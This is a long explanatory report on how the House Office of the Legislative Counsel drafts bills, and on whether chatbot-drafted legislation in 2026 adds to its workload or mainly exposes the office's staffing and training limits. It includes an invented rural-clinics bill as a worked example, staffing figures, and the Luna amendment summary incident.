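# AI-drafted bills and the workload of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel in 2026

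## How the House Office of the Legislative Counsel drafts a bill

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel is the nonpartisan legal staff that turns policy ideas into bill text for the US House of Representatives. In August 2026 Politico reported that congressional aides and outside groups were writing legislation with chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and that the office was struggling to keep up. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, one person who had advised the office on the technology told Politico that the office's lawyers spend more time fixing these drafts than they would spend writing the bills from scratch.

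### The office and its duties

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel works for the members and committees of the House. A citizen with an idea for a law has to take it to a representative, according to the office's home page. The Senate has its own drafting staff, the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel. The legal scholars Cross and Gluck (2023) count the two offices among nine nonpartisan institutions "without which Congress as we know it could not function".

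Professional drafting in the House began in 1916 as an experiment. A research fund at Columbia University offered the service, and Middleton Beaman, a Columbia law professor, spent the next two years helping the Committee on Ways and Means with several bills, according to an archived history by the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. Congress then made the work permanent by creating the Legislative Drafting Service, which had a House branch and a Senate branch. *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel* (Ballou, 2022) gives the founding date as February 24, 1919. The House branch received its own charter in 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014).

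The 1970 charter is still in force in title 2 of the United States Code, the official arrangement of federal law by subject. Under the text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2022 Edition* (2022), the office's purpose is to help the House reach a "clear, faithful, and coherent expression of legislative policies". The client chooses the policies, and the lawyers must stay impartial about them. They may not argue for or against any bill, unless the Speaker or a committee asks for comment on a proposal that directly affects the office's own functions. The Speaker must appoint the head of the office, the Legislative Counsel, without regard to party.

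The charter also places every communication between the office and a member or committee under the attorney-client relationship, so members on opposite sides of an issue can confide in the same staff. The rule makes the Politico complaint harder to test, because outsiders cannot inspect the drafts that arrive at the office or the corrections its lawyers make. Public knowledge comes mostly from testimony and interviews.

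Almost all of the office's work begins with a request. Its charter lists two services for individual members: preparing drafts, and giving "drafting advice with respect to drafts of legislation prepared by others". Repairing outside drafts has been part of the job for more than fifty years, and the second service covers an AI draft from a member's staff. With the Speaker's approval, the Legislative Counsel may put reasonable limits on the share of the office's resources that any one member receives. When requests compete, the office gives priority to legislation close to a floor vote, a committee markup (the session at which a committee amends a bill) or a conference with the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

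No House rule requires members to use the office, though its use is "nearly universal", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023). A member could therefore introduce a chatbot's text unreviewed.

### From an idea to a list of decisions

Suppose that a member wants the federal government to do more for rural clinics, including clinics in Puerto Rico and Guam, and that an aide emails this idea to the office. (The request is invented, and so is the statute that it will turn out to concern.)

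The office first has to find out how much help the client wants. Warren Burke, the current Legislative Counsel, told appropriators in 2025 that not all clients want full legal review. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* describes a new formatting-only track for those who do not, in which the office puts the client's own text into bill format without checking the law. The clinic request comes with no text, so it goes to a lawyer who specializes in health programs. Most of the office's lawyers keep to a few subjects, and many work closely with the committees that handle them.

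That lawyer starts with questions. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide for clients that the office revised in June, begins with the problem to be solved and the specific means of solving it. Some policies turn out to need no new law, because an existing statute already covers them or because it would make more sense to press an agency to enforce the law differently. If the client still wants binding legislation, the guide has a list of points to settle. Applied to the clinics, they look something like this:

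- Scope: does "State" include the territories and the District of Columbia? Does the policy cover clinics run by companies as well as those run by individual doctors?
- Administration: which federal agency pays out the money, or do the states do it?
- Enforcement: what happens to a recipient that breaks the conditions, and is any penalty civil or criminal?
- Timing: when does the change start, how long does the agency need to prepare, and what happens to clinics already in a program?
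- Existing law: does any current statute conflict with the plan?

Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI struggles with whether money should be a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant. A nonprofit clinic that owes no income tax, for example, gains nothing from a deduction but can benefit from a grant. An aide who asks for "funding" may not have thought about the difference.

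This conversation is part of the drafting. Each answer determines particular words in the bill, and often nobody realizes an answer is needed until they try to write the sentence. A finished text, whether written by a person or an AI, already contains answers to most of these questions, even if nobody chose them. The Next Web repeats an example that a person who works with the office gave to Politico, in which a bill that defines a state as one of the 50 states can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal program. Such a definition looks fine on the page, so the lawyer can discover the problem only by asking the client who was supposed to benefit.

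If a client is never asked that question, a court might not correct any resulting mistake. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a court may apply a provision's clear language even where the result looks unintended, unless the provision contains an obvious technical error.

The answers also determine what type of measure to draft. Congress makes law through bills and joint resolutions, which both chambers must pass before they go to the President. (A joint resolution proposing a constitutional amendment goes to the states instead.) Simple and concurrent resolutions do not become law, and the chambers use them for internal business and statements of opinion. The clinic plan spends federal money, so it needs a bill.

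The next choice is whether that bill should stand alone or amend an existing statute. The office's guide suggests writing a standalone bill for a temporary policy that would clutter a permanent law, and amending an existing law when its definitions and enforcement rules would be useful. In this case the lawyer finds an existing law that is simpler to amend, the Rural Clinic Grants Act of 1994. Section 5 of that act lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services pay a state up to $50,000 a year for each rural clinic.

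### Finding the text that is actually the law

A bill that amends a statute must identify the words it changes, and in federal law the obvious place to look them up is often the wrong one to cite.

A new federal law first appears as a separate document, the slip law. At the end of each session of Congress, the slip laws are compiled in order of enactment in the Statutes at Large. It is very difficult to find all the law on one subject there, so a different House body, the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, sorts the general and permanent provisions by subject into the 54 titles of the United States Code. The office may split one law among several places in the Code. It usually changes section numbers and cross-references, and sometimes makes small changes to the wording.

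Some titles of the Code, called positive law titles, are themselves law. Congress has enacted each of them as a whole and repealed the older statutes it restates. Title 10, on the armed forces, is one. Other titles are editorial compilations. Title 42, on public health and welfare, gathers many separately enacted statutes, including the Social Security Act, but Congress has never enacted the title itself. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *The Term "Positive Law"* notes that the contents of such a title are still law. However, if the wording in Title 42 differs from the wording in the Statutes at Large, the Statutes at Large control. A compiled title is "prima facie" evidence of the law, which a court accepts until someone shows that the underlying statute reads differently. A positive law title is "legal" evidence, and the Office's *Positive Law Codification* explains that no one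 needs to consult another source, barring an unlikely printing error.

This untidy arrangement dates back to 1874, when Congress enacted a restatement of all its laws in 74 titles and repealed the originals, even though the new text had numerous errors. When a House committee tried the same approach in the early 1920s, the Senate objected to the repeals. The compromise was the Code of 1926, which left the old laws in force and had only presumptive authority, according to slides by the Office of the Law Revision Counsel (*Positive Law Codification*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Roy Fitzgerald, added a note asking readers to help "search out errors and correct them". Since 1947 Congress has been enacting the Code title by title. The 27 titles enacted so far, out of 54, make up only about a quarter of the Code.

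If the provision to be amended is in a positive law title, the bill cites the Code, as in "section 32901 of title 49, United States Code". If it is not, the bill cites the underlying statute, as in "section 325 of the Communications Act of 1934". For most of the Code, therefore, a person who copies a section's Code number into a bill as the provision to be amended cites a compilation instead of the law itself.

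Drafters who work from the underlying statute can also make mistakes, because nobody updates slip laws or the Statutes at Large when a later law amends them. The guide illustrates this with section 102 of the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, which appears in the Code as section 2612 of title 29, a compiled title. The 1993 slip law lacks two subparagraphs that Congress added later. The Code includes them but uses its own section number. The office therefore keeps its own compilations of statutes, which incorporate amendments and preserve the statutes' own numbering. It publishes some of them, and the guide calls access to one "an enormous drafting aid".

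### Writing the amending language

A bill can change the text of an existing law in three ways, which the Congressional Research Service (2008) lists as inserting new words, striking old ones, and striking words while inserting others in their place. The rural clinic bill uses the first and the third. Its main section might read:

> SEC. 2. GRANTS FOR RURAL CLINICS.
>
> (a) IN GENERAL.—Section 5 of the Rural Clinic Grants Act of 1994 (42 U.S.C. 99905) is amended—
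>
> (1) in subsection (a), by striking "$50,000" and inserting "$75,000"; and
>
> (2) by adding at the end the following:
>
> "(d) STATE DEFINED.—In this section, the term 'State' means each of the several States, the District of Columbia, and each territory of the United States.".
>
> (b) EFFECTIVE DATE.—The amendments made by subsection (a) shall take effect on October 1, 2027.

The opening words of subsection (a) name the law that the bill changes. They cite the 1994 act because title 42 is a compilation, and the Code number in parentheses is only a convenience for readers. If the program were in a positive law title, the bill would cite the Code directly. The *Readable Legislation Act of 2022*, a real bill that would have set a standard style for amendments, does this when it amends "chapter 2 of title 1, United States Code".

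Paragraph (1) specifies where in section 5 the change falls, which words to strike and which to insert. It works only if section 5 contains the exact words to be struck. If an earlier Congress had already raised the figure to $60,000, there would be nothing to strike.

Paragraph (2) adds a new subsection. Drafters call the added text "inside the quotes" and the instructions around it "outside the quotes". Text inside the quotes becomes part of the 1994 act, so "this section" there means section 5 of that act, even though the words appear in section 2 of the bill. If the drafter had written "this Act", intending the new bill, the definition would have applied to the whole 1994 act. Any definitions already in that act will also apply to the new subsection, so the drafter has to read the rest of the act before adding to it.

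The verb in the definition also matters, because the office uses "means" for a complete list and "includes" for an open one. Tribal governments are not on this list, so they cannot receive a grant as a "State". The member may want that result, but if not, nothing in the text shows that the omission is a mistake.

Subsection (b), which sets the effective date, stays outside the quotation marks and refers to "the amendments made by subsection (a)" because the date determines when the 1994 act changes. Without subsection (b), the changes would take effect on the day the bill became law.

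An inexperienced drafter might also add a clause authorizing "such sums as may be necessary". The office's guide calls this clause superfluous when it names no years. A law that permits the government to act already implies permission to appropriate unlimited money for that purpose, so the reason to include an authorization clause is to cap the amount or the number of years. A clause that looks like boilerplate can therefore require the lawyer to ask the client whether the member wants a cap.

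### Revision and introduction

The office sends the first draft to the client, and it usually raises more questions. The aide may see the definition of "State" and remember the tribal clinics, or a committee's staff may want a different agency in charge. A bill may need several drafts before it is ready, and a client can bring the office in at any stage. Sometimes the lawyer and the aide work through the text together. Burke says these sessions are the main way the office teaches congressional staff to understand legislation, and that excessive workload leaves too little time for them.

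Much of the office's drafting never becomes public. In the 118th Congress (2023–2024), the office prepared 30,494 bills, while members introduced 10,564.

When the client is satisfied, the office puts the text into the House's standard form. A long title states what the bill would do. Next comes the enacting clause, which begins "Be it enacted", usually followed by a short title for citing the law. The office leaves blanks for the bill's number and the committee that will receive it.

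Introducing a bill is quick. The member signs it and drops it in the "hopper", a box at the clerk's desk on the House floor, or an authorized aide emails it. The bill must come with a statement of the constitutional power it rests on, although the clerk checks only that the statement is there. The House then gives the bill a number, and the Speaker refers it to one or more committees, nearly always on the advice of the House Parliamentarian.

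From that point the bill belongs to the House, and its sponsor can no longer change it, even to fix a cosmetic error. According to the Congressional Research Service, a sponsor who finds a mistake after referral must seek an amendment in committee or on the floor, or introduce a corrected version as a new bill.

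## The view that AI drafts cost the office more time than they save

An aide can use a chatbot to turn a policy idea into something that looks like a finished bill without speaking to a lawyer. According to Politico's sources, drafting the bill then takes longer overall.

### The Politico report

Politico published Owen Dahlkamp's article on August 17, 2026. According to The Next Web, Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, and Politico withheld several names because those people lacked permission to speak on the record. Four congressional staff members involved in drafting said AI use was becoming routine in the House. One House staff member called it "absolutely terrifying" and said "no one is thinking about it yet."

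The claim that the office spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than it would spend drafting from scratch comes from one person. The Next Web says this person has advised the office on AI, while Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* attributes the same words to one of Politico's anonymous staff members. In Gizmodo's longer account, the speaker blames people and organizations outside Congress for "going to Claude or ChatGPT to draft the legislative language itself".

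It would help to know which description of the speaker is right. A technology adviser may have heard complaints from many of the office's lawyers without ever repairing a bill. A staff member would know how long the office took over their own requests but, because of confidentiality, not over anyone else's. Neither description identifies the speaker as one of the lawyers who do the repairs. Ballou, who did that work for years and spoke on the record, is quoted on the mistakes AI makes but gives no estimate of hours.

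Politico worded its claim more carefully than the adviser did. It wrote that the lawyers must "spend significantly more time reviewing and rewriting the proposals", as quoted in TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026). If, to use invented numbers, an ordinary outside draft takes two hours to review, an AI draft takes four, and writing the same bill from scratch takes six, Politico's sentence would be true even though the adviser's would be false.

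Much of the later coverage left out this difference. The Next Web opened its story by stating the adviser's claim as fact. Moon (2026), in Engadget's *AI-Generated Bills Are Reportedly Causing Problems In The Capitol*, wrote that error-riddled AI bills had overwhelmed the office. These articles all rely on Dahlkamp's interviews, so having several of them does not strengthen the evidence.

### Burke's testimony

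Better evidence comes from Warren Burke, who heads the office. The House Appropriations Committee's *Budget Hearing* (2026) lists Burke as a witness for a hearing on March 17, 2026. In testimony quoted by The Next Web, Burke wrote, "In the near term, we are bracing for AI to expand our workload." Burke added that text from outside entities often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a human or a computer produced it. Five months later, Burke declined to comment for Politico's article.

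Burke signed this statement and can see all of the office's work, which the adviser may not be able to do. But the statement is weaker than the adviser's claim. "Bracing" refers to work that Burke expected. The remark about review time applies to drafts from a trade association's lawyer as well as from a chatbot, so it gives no reason to think that AI drafts take longer to handle than other outside drafts. It also leaves open whether the office's lawyers would have finished sooner without a draft. Burke also had a reason to stress the office's workload at a budget hearing, though it may be as heavy as Burke described.

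Burke's tone on AI changed over a year. In April 2025 Burke gave AI one sentence of testimony, which mentioned the office's efforts with others in the legislative branch to "better understand" its uses, benefits and risks. That summer the House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot, and in January 2026 it let members' offices start signing up for them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, which carries reporting by The Washington Post. By March Burke was warning appropriators. This sequence fits the view that wider access to chatbots was beginning to create work for the lawyers, although Burke may also have been reacting to the general talk about AI in Washington.

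House lawyers already had misgivings about AI drafting in January 2024. At a hearing that month, The Washington Times (2024) reported, a member named Griffith described AI as a tool for anyone who wants "to make a quick amendment". John Clocker, an official in the House's administrative office, said that legal counsel were "concerned about the appropriate use of drafting legislative language". Griffith answered that this was for the member to decide.

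### Why a finished draft might slow the lawyer down

The history of tax drafting suggests why a lawyer might be worse off with a draft than without one. For much of the postwar period, the main drafter of tax bills in the House was Ward Hussey, a longtime Legislative Counsel. According to TaxProf Blog, members of Congress might first agree on a policy in outline, in what they called a conceptual markup. Hussey then grilled the staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives. He and a colleague, John Buckley, wrote statutory language only after this questioning.

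A chatbot reverses the order by giving the aide statutory language first, and the questions that Hussey would have asked may never come up. An AI draft of the rural clinics bill from the previous section would probably arrive with "State" already defined. The lawyer would have to read the definition, notice that it leaves out the tribal clinics, and then ask the aide whether the member meant to leave them out. If the aide had sent only the idea, the lawyer would have asked about tribal clinics at the start. The lawyer has the same conversation with the aide either way, but with an AI draft also has to read the text and take it apart.

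This argument applies even if AI writes legal text well. A chatbot could cite every statute correctly and still guess at what the member wants, because nobody told it. The argument would be much weaker if the aide had settled the policy before asking for text, or if the chatbot had asked the right questions along the way. According to TaxProf Blog, AI used in this back-and-forth way might even restore some of the expertise that Congress has lost.

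The same history suggests that AI did not start the problem. In the mid-1990s, the House's tax-writing committee, Ways and Means, gave up purely conceptual markups and began to require legislative language beforehand. Outside groups also came to supply more of the proposals. Text was therefore arriving ahead of settled policy some thirty years before people asked chatbots to draft bills. Chatbots make it easier for people with no drafting experience to produce such text.

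Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute goes further, telling Politico that AI has many good uses but cannot draft "legislation that you would want to enact into law", The Next Web reported. In testimony to House appropriators the same month as Burke's, Schuman (2026) favored developing suitable AI tools inside Congress, including generative ones.

But Schuman's standard is high. An experienced lawyer's first draft may not be fit to enact either, which is partly why the office often produces several versions of a bill. A draft that falls well short of a finished law can still save the lawyer an afternoon if it records the client's decisions correctly. Schuman also names no model or test in the quoted remark, and AI models have been improving quickly. The remark supports keeping lawyers in the process, but it does little to show that they would work faster without the AI draft.

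The Congressional Research Service tested AI on a different task, its backlog of bill summaries. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3 percent of the results met the service's standards, according to FedScoop (2026). This is discouraging for AI drafting, since a summary only has to describe an existing text. But Donfried was also asking for $1.6 million a year for more specialized models and five data scientists and AI developers, so the result may reflect the limits of the service's tools more than those of the best tools available. The pass rate is also a poor guide to how long the summaries would take to fix, because one that needs a single sentence changed fails just as a useless one does.

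### How congressional staff use chatbots

AI drafts can burden the office only if congressional staff or outside groups are writing bills with AI in some quantity. Staff do use chatbots. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff members for the article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, and found them using AI for speeches, news releases, constituent mail, hearing questions and amendments. The House has conditionally approved Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT Pro and Claude Pro, according to a review by the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation cited in Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing*.

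Most of the known uses of AI in House offices produce nothing that would reach a drafting lawyer. Sydney Broome, press secretary to Rep. Cleo Fields, asks Claude for the names and contact details of local reporters. Broome estimates that AI saves three or four hours a week, but will not use it to write anything in the member's name. Zachary Florman, an aide to Rep. Laura Friedman, spent his own time building a bot that tracks upcoming House votes and summarizes the bills. Rep. Keith Self's staff made a tool that summarizes introduced bills and recommends floor strategies for less than a dollar a run, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. The finding that first drafts were the most common use of ChatGPT in House offices has limited relevance, because Clocker gave that answer in January 2024 and the examples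 in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Innovation Within the Legislative Branch* are testimony and questions for witnesses rather than bills.

There are fewer reports of staff using AI for legal text. One Republican aide told the Post that he writes appropriations amendments with Copilot. The clearest public case is the Byrd Bot, which the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House Republicans, announced in January 2026. The name refers to the Senate's Byrd Rule, which requires every provision of a reconciliation bill to affect the budget. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the group promised in its own summary that the bot would help Republicans "generate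 compliant legislative text". So at least one large and well-organized group in the House openly intends to produce bill text with AI, but this doesn't show how much of that text has gone to the office.

House guidance permits this kind of drafting. The Post obtained the internal policies, which forbid staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot or to finalize legislation with one. An aide may therefore send an AI draft to the office for correction. Because a person must finalize the bill, the office's lawyers have to check the text if the aide hasn't. Rep. Norma Torres, who sits on the Committee on House Administration, said in a statement to Politico that responsibility for legislation belongs to members and their staff and "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot".

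The rules may not affect behavior much. Most of the staff members who spoke to the Post did not know them, and nobody could name anyone whom either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. A former senior Republican aide, whose office subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude, called the situation there "a free-for-all".

### The Luna amendment

The best-known incident of 2026 involved the summary of an amendment that Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed in June to H.R. 8800, the annual defense authorization bill. The amendment was about military operations at the southwest land border. Luna's office supplied the short summary, which appeared on the House Rules Committee's website, according to The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*. The middle of the summary contained the time 11:25 AM, four question marks and the words "Claude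 responded:". The Advocate reported that John Hudson, a Washington Post reporter, was the first to share it on social media. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to June 24.

Hudson's caption joked that Claude had written the amendment, and The New Republic's headline went as far as calling it a "National Security Bill". Luna denied that AI had written it. According to The Verge's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment*, she said her staff had used AI for "spellcheck" in the summary and that "NO Legislation is ever drafted with AI." She also wrote that "Most staff use it", and later that she had told her staff to double check. Gizmodo reported that one of her posts seemed to confirm that AI had at least edited a bill, but she deleted it and posted another saying AI was used only for the summary. She later told the Post that there was nothing illegal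 about a staff member "doing a summary" with Claude.

The words "Claude responded:" are compatible with Luna's account. A chatbot asked only to fix a paragraph's spelling will normally return the whole paragraph, and a careless user may copy the label along with it. The label therefore does not show who wrote the summary, and it is no evidence about the amendment. The deleted post is the only hint of anything more. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments to the bill, has the summary without the label. This version opens with the same words that had followed the label, so whoever corrected the summary kept at least that part of Claude's reply.

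The summary has no legal force and is weak evidence about the office's workload, but it does show that a member's staff posted AI output on a public website without reading it through. A lawyer who receives a long AI draft from a busy member's office can't safely assume that anyone there has checked its definitions.

### Counting AI drafts

Nobody has published a count of the AI drafts that reach the office, and an accurate count would be difficult. One staff member told Politico that people who use AI tend not to mention it because it still feels taboo. Politico also reported that neither chamber is known to have voted on a bill written entirely by AI, but with so little disclosure, one could have gone unnoticed. The number of Copilot licenses can't substitute for a count, because about half of the 6,000 are in use, mostly for unknown purposes. That number also excludes staff with their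 own ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and all outside groups.

The secrecy also makes the lawyers' own impressions less reliable. If clients do not label AI drafts, a lawyer has to guess which ones they are, most likely from an error such as a citation to a law that does not exist. A good AI draft, or a poor one that a careful aide has cleaned up, looks like any other outside draft. Lawyers may therefore remember AI drafts as worse, and slower to work on, than they are on average. They could also make the opposite mistake if they spend a day untangling a smoothly worded AI draft and assume the aide wrote it.

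Time records would help, but the office has not published any. Burke's 2025 testimony gives the numbers of requests, bills, amendments and attorneys, but not the hours each request takes. The office may already have the data for a rough estimate. Its document system keeps each client's emails and drafts together, so the lawyers could compare how many days and versions were needed for requests that arrived with text and those that arrived as ideas. Harder bills may be more likely to arrive with text, so the comparison would have to match bills of similar length and subject. Confidentiality need not prevent the office from publishing the results, since it already publishes totals for its confidential requests.

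## The view that the office's limited capacity is the main problem

On one view, the office's problem in 2026 is mainly a shortage of experienced people, and AI drafts are the latest addition to their workload. TaxProf Blog makes a similar argument, treating the AI bills as part of "a decades-long erosion of Congress's ability to channel policy through institutional expertise". The office was already trying to grow in April 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when it sent House appropriators a plan called the Strategy for Increasing Capacity, according to Ballou's 2024 testimony.

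### More lawyers, with less experience

Ballou's 2024 testimony gives staffing for the first year of each two-year Congress, and Burke's 2025 testimony gives it for the second, so together their figures form one series. The last row comes from Burke's March 2026 testimony, as reported by The Next Web.

| Year | Attorneys | Average years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 49 | 16.4 |
| 2018 | 47 | 15.5 |
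| 2019 | 49 | 14.4 |
| 2020 | 53 | 12.8 |
| 2021 | 57 | 11.8 |
| 2022 | 59 | 12.3 |
| 2023 | 61 | 12.7 |
| 2024 | 68 | 11.4 |
| April 2025 | 73 | 12.1 |
| 2025 session | 78 | about 11.2 (calculated) |

The percentages in the testimony have different base years. In April 2025 Burke compared the office with 2018, the second year of the 115th Congress. The number of attorneys had risen 55 percent, from 47 to 73, while average experience had fallen 22 percent, from 15.5 years to 12.1. The 2026 figures start from the 116th Congress and show attorneys up 59 percent, to 78, and experience again down 22 percent. The office had 49 attorneys in the first year of that Congress and 53 in the second, and only 49 gives a 59 percent rise. The base year must therefore be 2019, which puts average experience in 2025 at about 11.2 years. Comparing the 55 percent directly with the 59 percent makes it look as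 though the office hardly grew between the two statements. Measured from 2018, the rise to 78 attorneys is 66 percent.

In this series, average experience fell by more than four years between 2017 and 2021, before AI drafts were an issue, and it has stayed between 11 and 13 years since 2020.

A fall in average length of service can also mislead, because every new graduate lowers the average even if nobody leaves. In 2018, 40 percent of the attorneys (about 19 people) had less than ten years' service, and about 28 had ten years or more. By 2025 the junior share had risen to 58 percent (about 45 people), but the office had grown enough that the senior group had also risen, to about 33. The office therefore gained a few senior attorneys, but each had roughly twice as many juniors to train as in 2018.

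The office has lost some of its most experienced attorneys. The share with at least 30 years' service fell from 19 percent (about nine people) in 2018 to 9 percent (six or seven) in April 2025. Four attorneys with a combined 52 years of drafting experience left in 2023. Ballou and Burke told appropriators that the cost of housing and childcare around Washington was hurting morale.

### The training bottleneck

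New attorneys do not relieve the office quickly because of what Burke calls the "training bottleneck". At a House roundtable in March 2025, Burke gave the example of the team that drafts bills on Medicare, Medicaid and health insurance. Burke said the team had lost people and for a year had only three attorneys to serve all 435 members (transcript, Committee on House Administration, *Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation*, 2025). Burke had just assigned a fourth and intended to add a fifth in July. The team knew it needed both, but Burke still called two additions in one year "a big ask".

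Only people who know Medicare law can teach a recruit to draft it, and they are the ones with the backlog. Formal training lasts two years and typically takes two trainers for each new attorney, according to Ballou. It covers drafting, House procedure, dealing with clients and the office's software. It can last longer in a field like health finance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three attorneys drafts for 40 hours a week, and that training a recruit takes eight hours a week from each of two attorneys. The team's drafting time falls from 120 hours to 104. It returns to 120 only when the recruit can do 16 hours' worth of usable work a week, which may take months. With two recruits, the team starts at 88 hours. The senior attorneys could shorten the training to keep up with the bills, but Ballou warned that rushed training produces overwhelmed attorneys who serve clients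 badly and tend to leave. When they leave, the office loses the hours it spent training them.

In fiscal 2025 Burke found a partial way around this. The office usually hires four to six attorneys a year, but that year it planned to hire 11, including four who had worked there before. (At the roundtable Burke gave the total as 15.) The four returning attorneys could draft from the first day and train the others. The office can't count on this every year because it needs former drafters who want to return.

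The shortage is worst when the House takes up the annual defense bill. Burke described an "all-hands-on-deck situation" in which even attorneys who know nothing about defense law help with the amendments. An AI draft that arrives during those weeks may go to a lawyer who doesn't know the subject and is therefore less likely to notice a plausible mistake.

### Less time to teach congressional staff

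The same senior lawyers also teach House staff how legislation works. Between the start of the 118th Congress and April 2024, more than 400 staff members took the office's interactive course, Leg Counsel 201, but Ballou said that drafting limited the lawyers' time for teaching. A year later Burke was planning a further course on the later stages of drafting. Burke said that staff turnover and the volume of legislation had made these skills especially necessary.

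Less teaching could lead to worse drafts. An aide who has worked through a bill with one of the office's lawyers knows that somebody has to decide whether "State" includes tribal governments, and can settle the point before asking a lawyer or a chatbot for text. Without that experience, an aide is more likely to submit whatever definition the chatbot produced. The lawyer then needs longer to review the draft and has less time to teach the next aide.

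This account is plausible, but nobody has published evidence that trained staff send in better requests. The office could test this by comparing requests from staff who have taken Leg Counsel 201 with those from staff who have not. The comparison would have to account for keen aides being more likely to sign up for a drafting course.

### Outside drafts before AI

Lobbyists and other outside groups were sending bill text to Congress long before chatbots existed. At the roundtable, Rep. Joe Morelle asked why members now file so many amendments to the defense bill. Drawing on comparisons with drafting offices in other countries, Burke said one possible reason is that the House gets "a lot" of text from outside groups. A request that comes with text may sound simple, but Burke said these drafts can be "some of the very hardest requests we get". The lawyer has to understand the draft and check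 that it carries out the member's policy and not just the lobbyist's, which may require reverse-engineering it.

Burke then said that AI might make this worse "if suddenly we are getting 30,000 drafts from AI". The House had not yet bought its Copilot licenses when Burke said this, so the warning to appropriators in March 2026 repeated a worry that was at least a year old. The warning is therefore weaker evidence that AI drafts had started to pile up in the meantime than a comparison of Burke's two written statements would suggest.

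All the checks that Burke listed for a lobbyist's text also apply to an AI draft. The lobbyist's text may be easier to handle because its author can usually explain each clause, while an aide who pastes in a chatbot's bill may have no idea why it defines "State" as it does. But a lobbyist may have slipped in an advantage for a client and not want to explain it. The lawyer has less reason to suspect a hidden purpose in an aide's AI draft, unless an outside group wrote the prompt.

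Research on tax bills helps explain how Congress came to rely so much on text from elsewhere. Ward Hussey could insist on settling the policy before writing a tax bill because very few people controlled the wording. For *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting* (2019), Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky interviewed government tax counsels about that older system. As TaxProf Blog summarizes their work, a small group of specialists, especially the House and Senate legislative counsel, turned members' broad choices into statutory language. After Ways and Means, under its chair Bill Archer, began to require text before its markups, the legislative counsel became involved earlier, and many people came to share the drafting authority that one or two had held.

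Committees were losing staff in the same period. George Yin's *Crafting Structural Tax Legislation in a Highly Polarized Congress* (2018) found that committee staffs grew rapidly in the 1970s and shrank after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, particularly sharply at Ways and Means. Partisan staff took a growing part in tax legislation after 1990, leaving the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose experts had helped shape the bills, to concentrate more on estimating revenue. Noveck (2025) testified to a House committee that committee staffs overall were roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980.

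These findings support a slightly different version of the capacity view. The office has been growing, but committees have fewer of the experts who used to work out a policy before anyone drafted it. As a result, more unsettled policy questions reach the office in drafts that look finished.

Starting with text has not always been a mistake. Yin's *Textualism, the Authoritativeness of Congressional Committee Reports, and Stanley Surrey* (2023) describes how tax bills around the Second World War turned into collections of small amendments that only specialists could follow. Middleton Beaman, who had begun the House's drafting service in 1916, and Stanley Surrey both played a part in this change. But the expert drafters also wrote committee reports alongside the bills, and members could use the reports to decide on the wording. Text and policy could develop together because the same experts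 worked on both. Tax has long had unusually strong expert staff, though, and a bill on rural clinics may never have had a drafter comparable to Ward Hussey.

### The office's funding

Congress has not severely underfunded the office. For fiscal 2025, Ballou requested $15.3 million, $629,000 more than the year before. Congress did not pass a regular spending bill for that year and mostly extended fiscal 2024 funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). Burke told the roundtable that the office could not stay at that funding level because it had 89 full-time positions in fiscal 2024 and expected 109 in fiscal 2026. Without more money, Burke said, the office would have to reverse its progress, and backlogs would go "through the roof".

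Burke asked for $18.4 million for fiscal 2026, and Congress provided slightly more. The White House's *Legislative Branch* (2026), the part of the president's budget that reproduces Congress's own requests, lists $18,740,000 for the office, about 28 percent more than in fiscal 2024.

For fiscal 2027 the office requested $19,202,000, an increase of 2.5 percent. Staff costs make up 93 percent of its spending, so pay raises could use up most of the increase and leave little for new positions. Burke warned appropriators about AI while making this modest request, so the warning is harder to dismiss as a bid for money. The small request may also mean that the office already had about as many recruits as it could train.

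The House Appropriations Committee's bill, H.R. 9010, would give the office everything it asked for. But it would cut total funding for House officers and employees by $7 million, according to a summary in the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Legislative Branch*. The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 28 on May 20, 2026. As of July 30, the Congressional Research Service listed no House floor vote or Senate action.

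The House cleared a stopgap measure on September 1 to fund the government through December 11, as Smith reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). As of December 7, lawmakers had not agreed on what would follow it, according to Political Wire's *Congress Faces Crunch Time for Government Funding* (2026). Stopgap laws usually hold spending at the previous year's rate, which for the office would be about $18.74 million a year.

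### Would more lawyers solve the problem?

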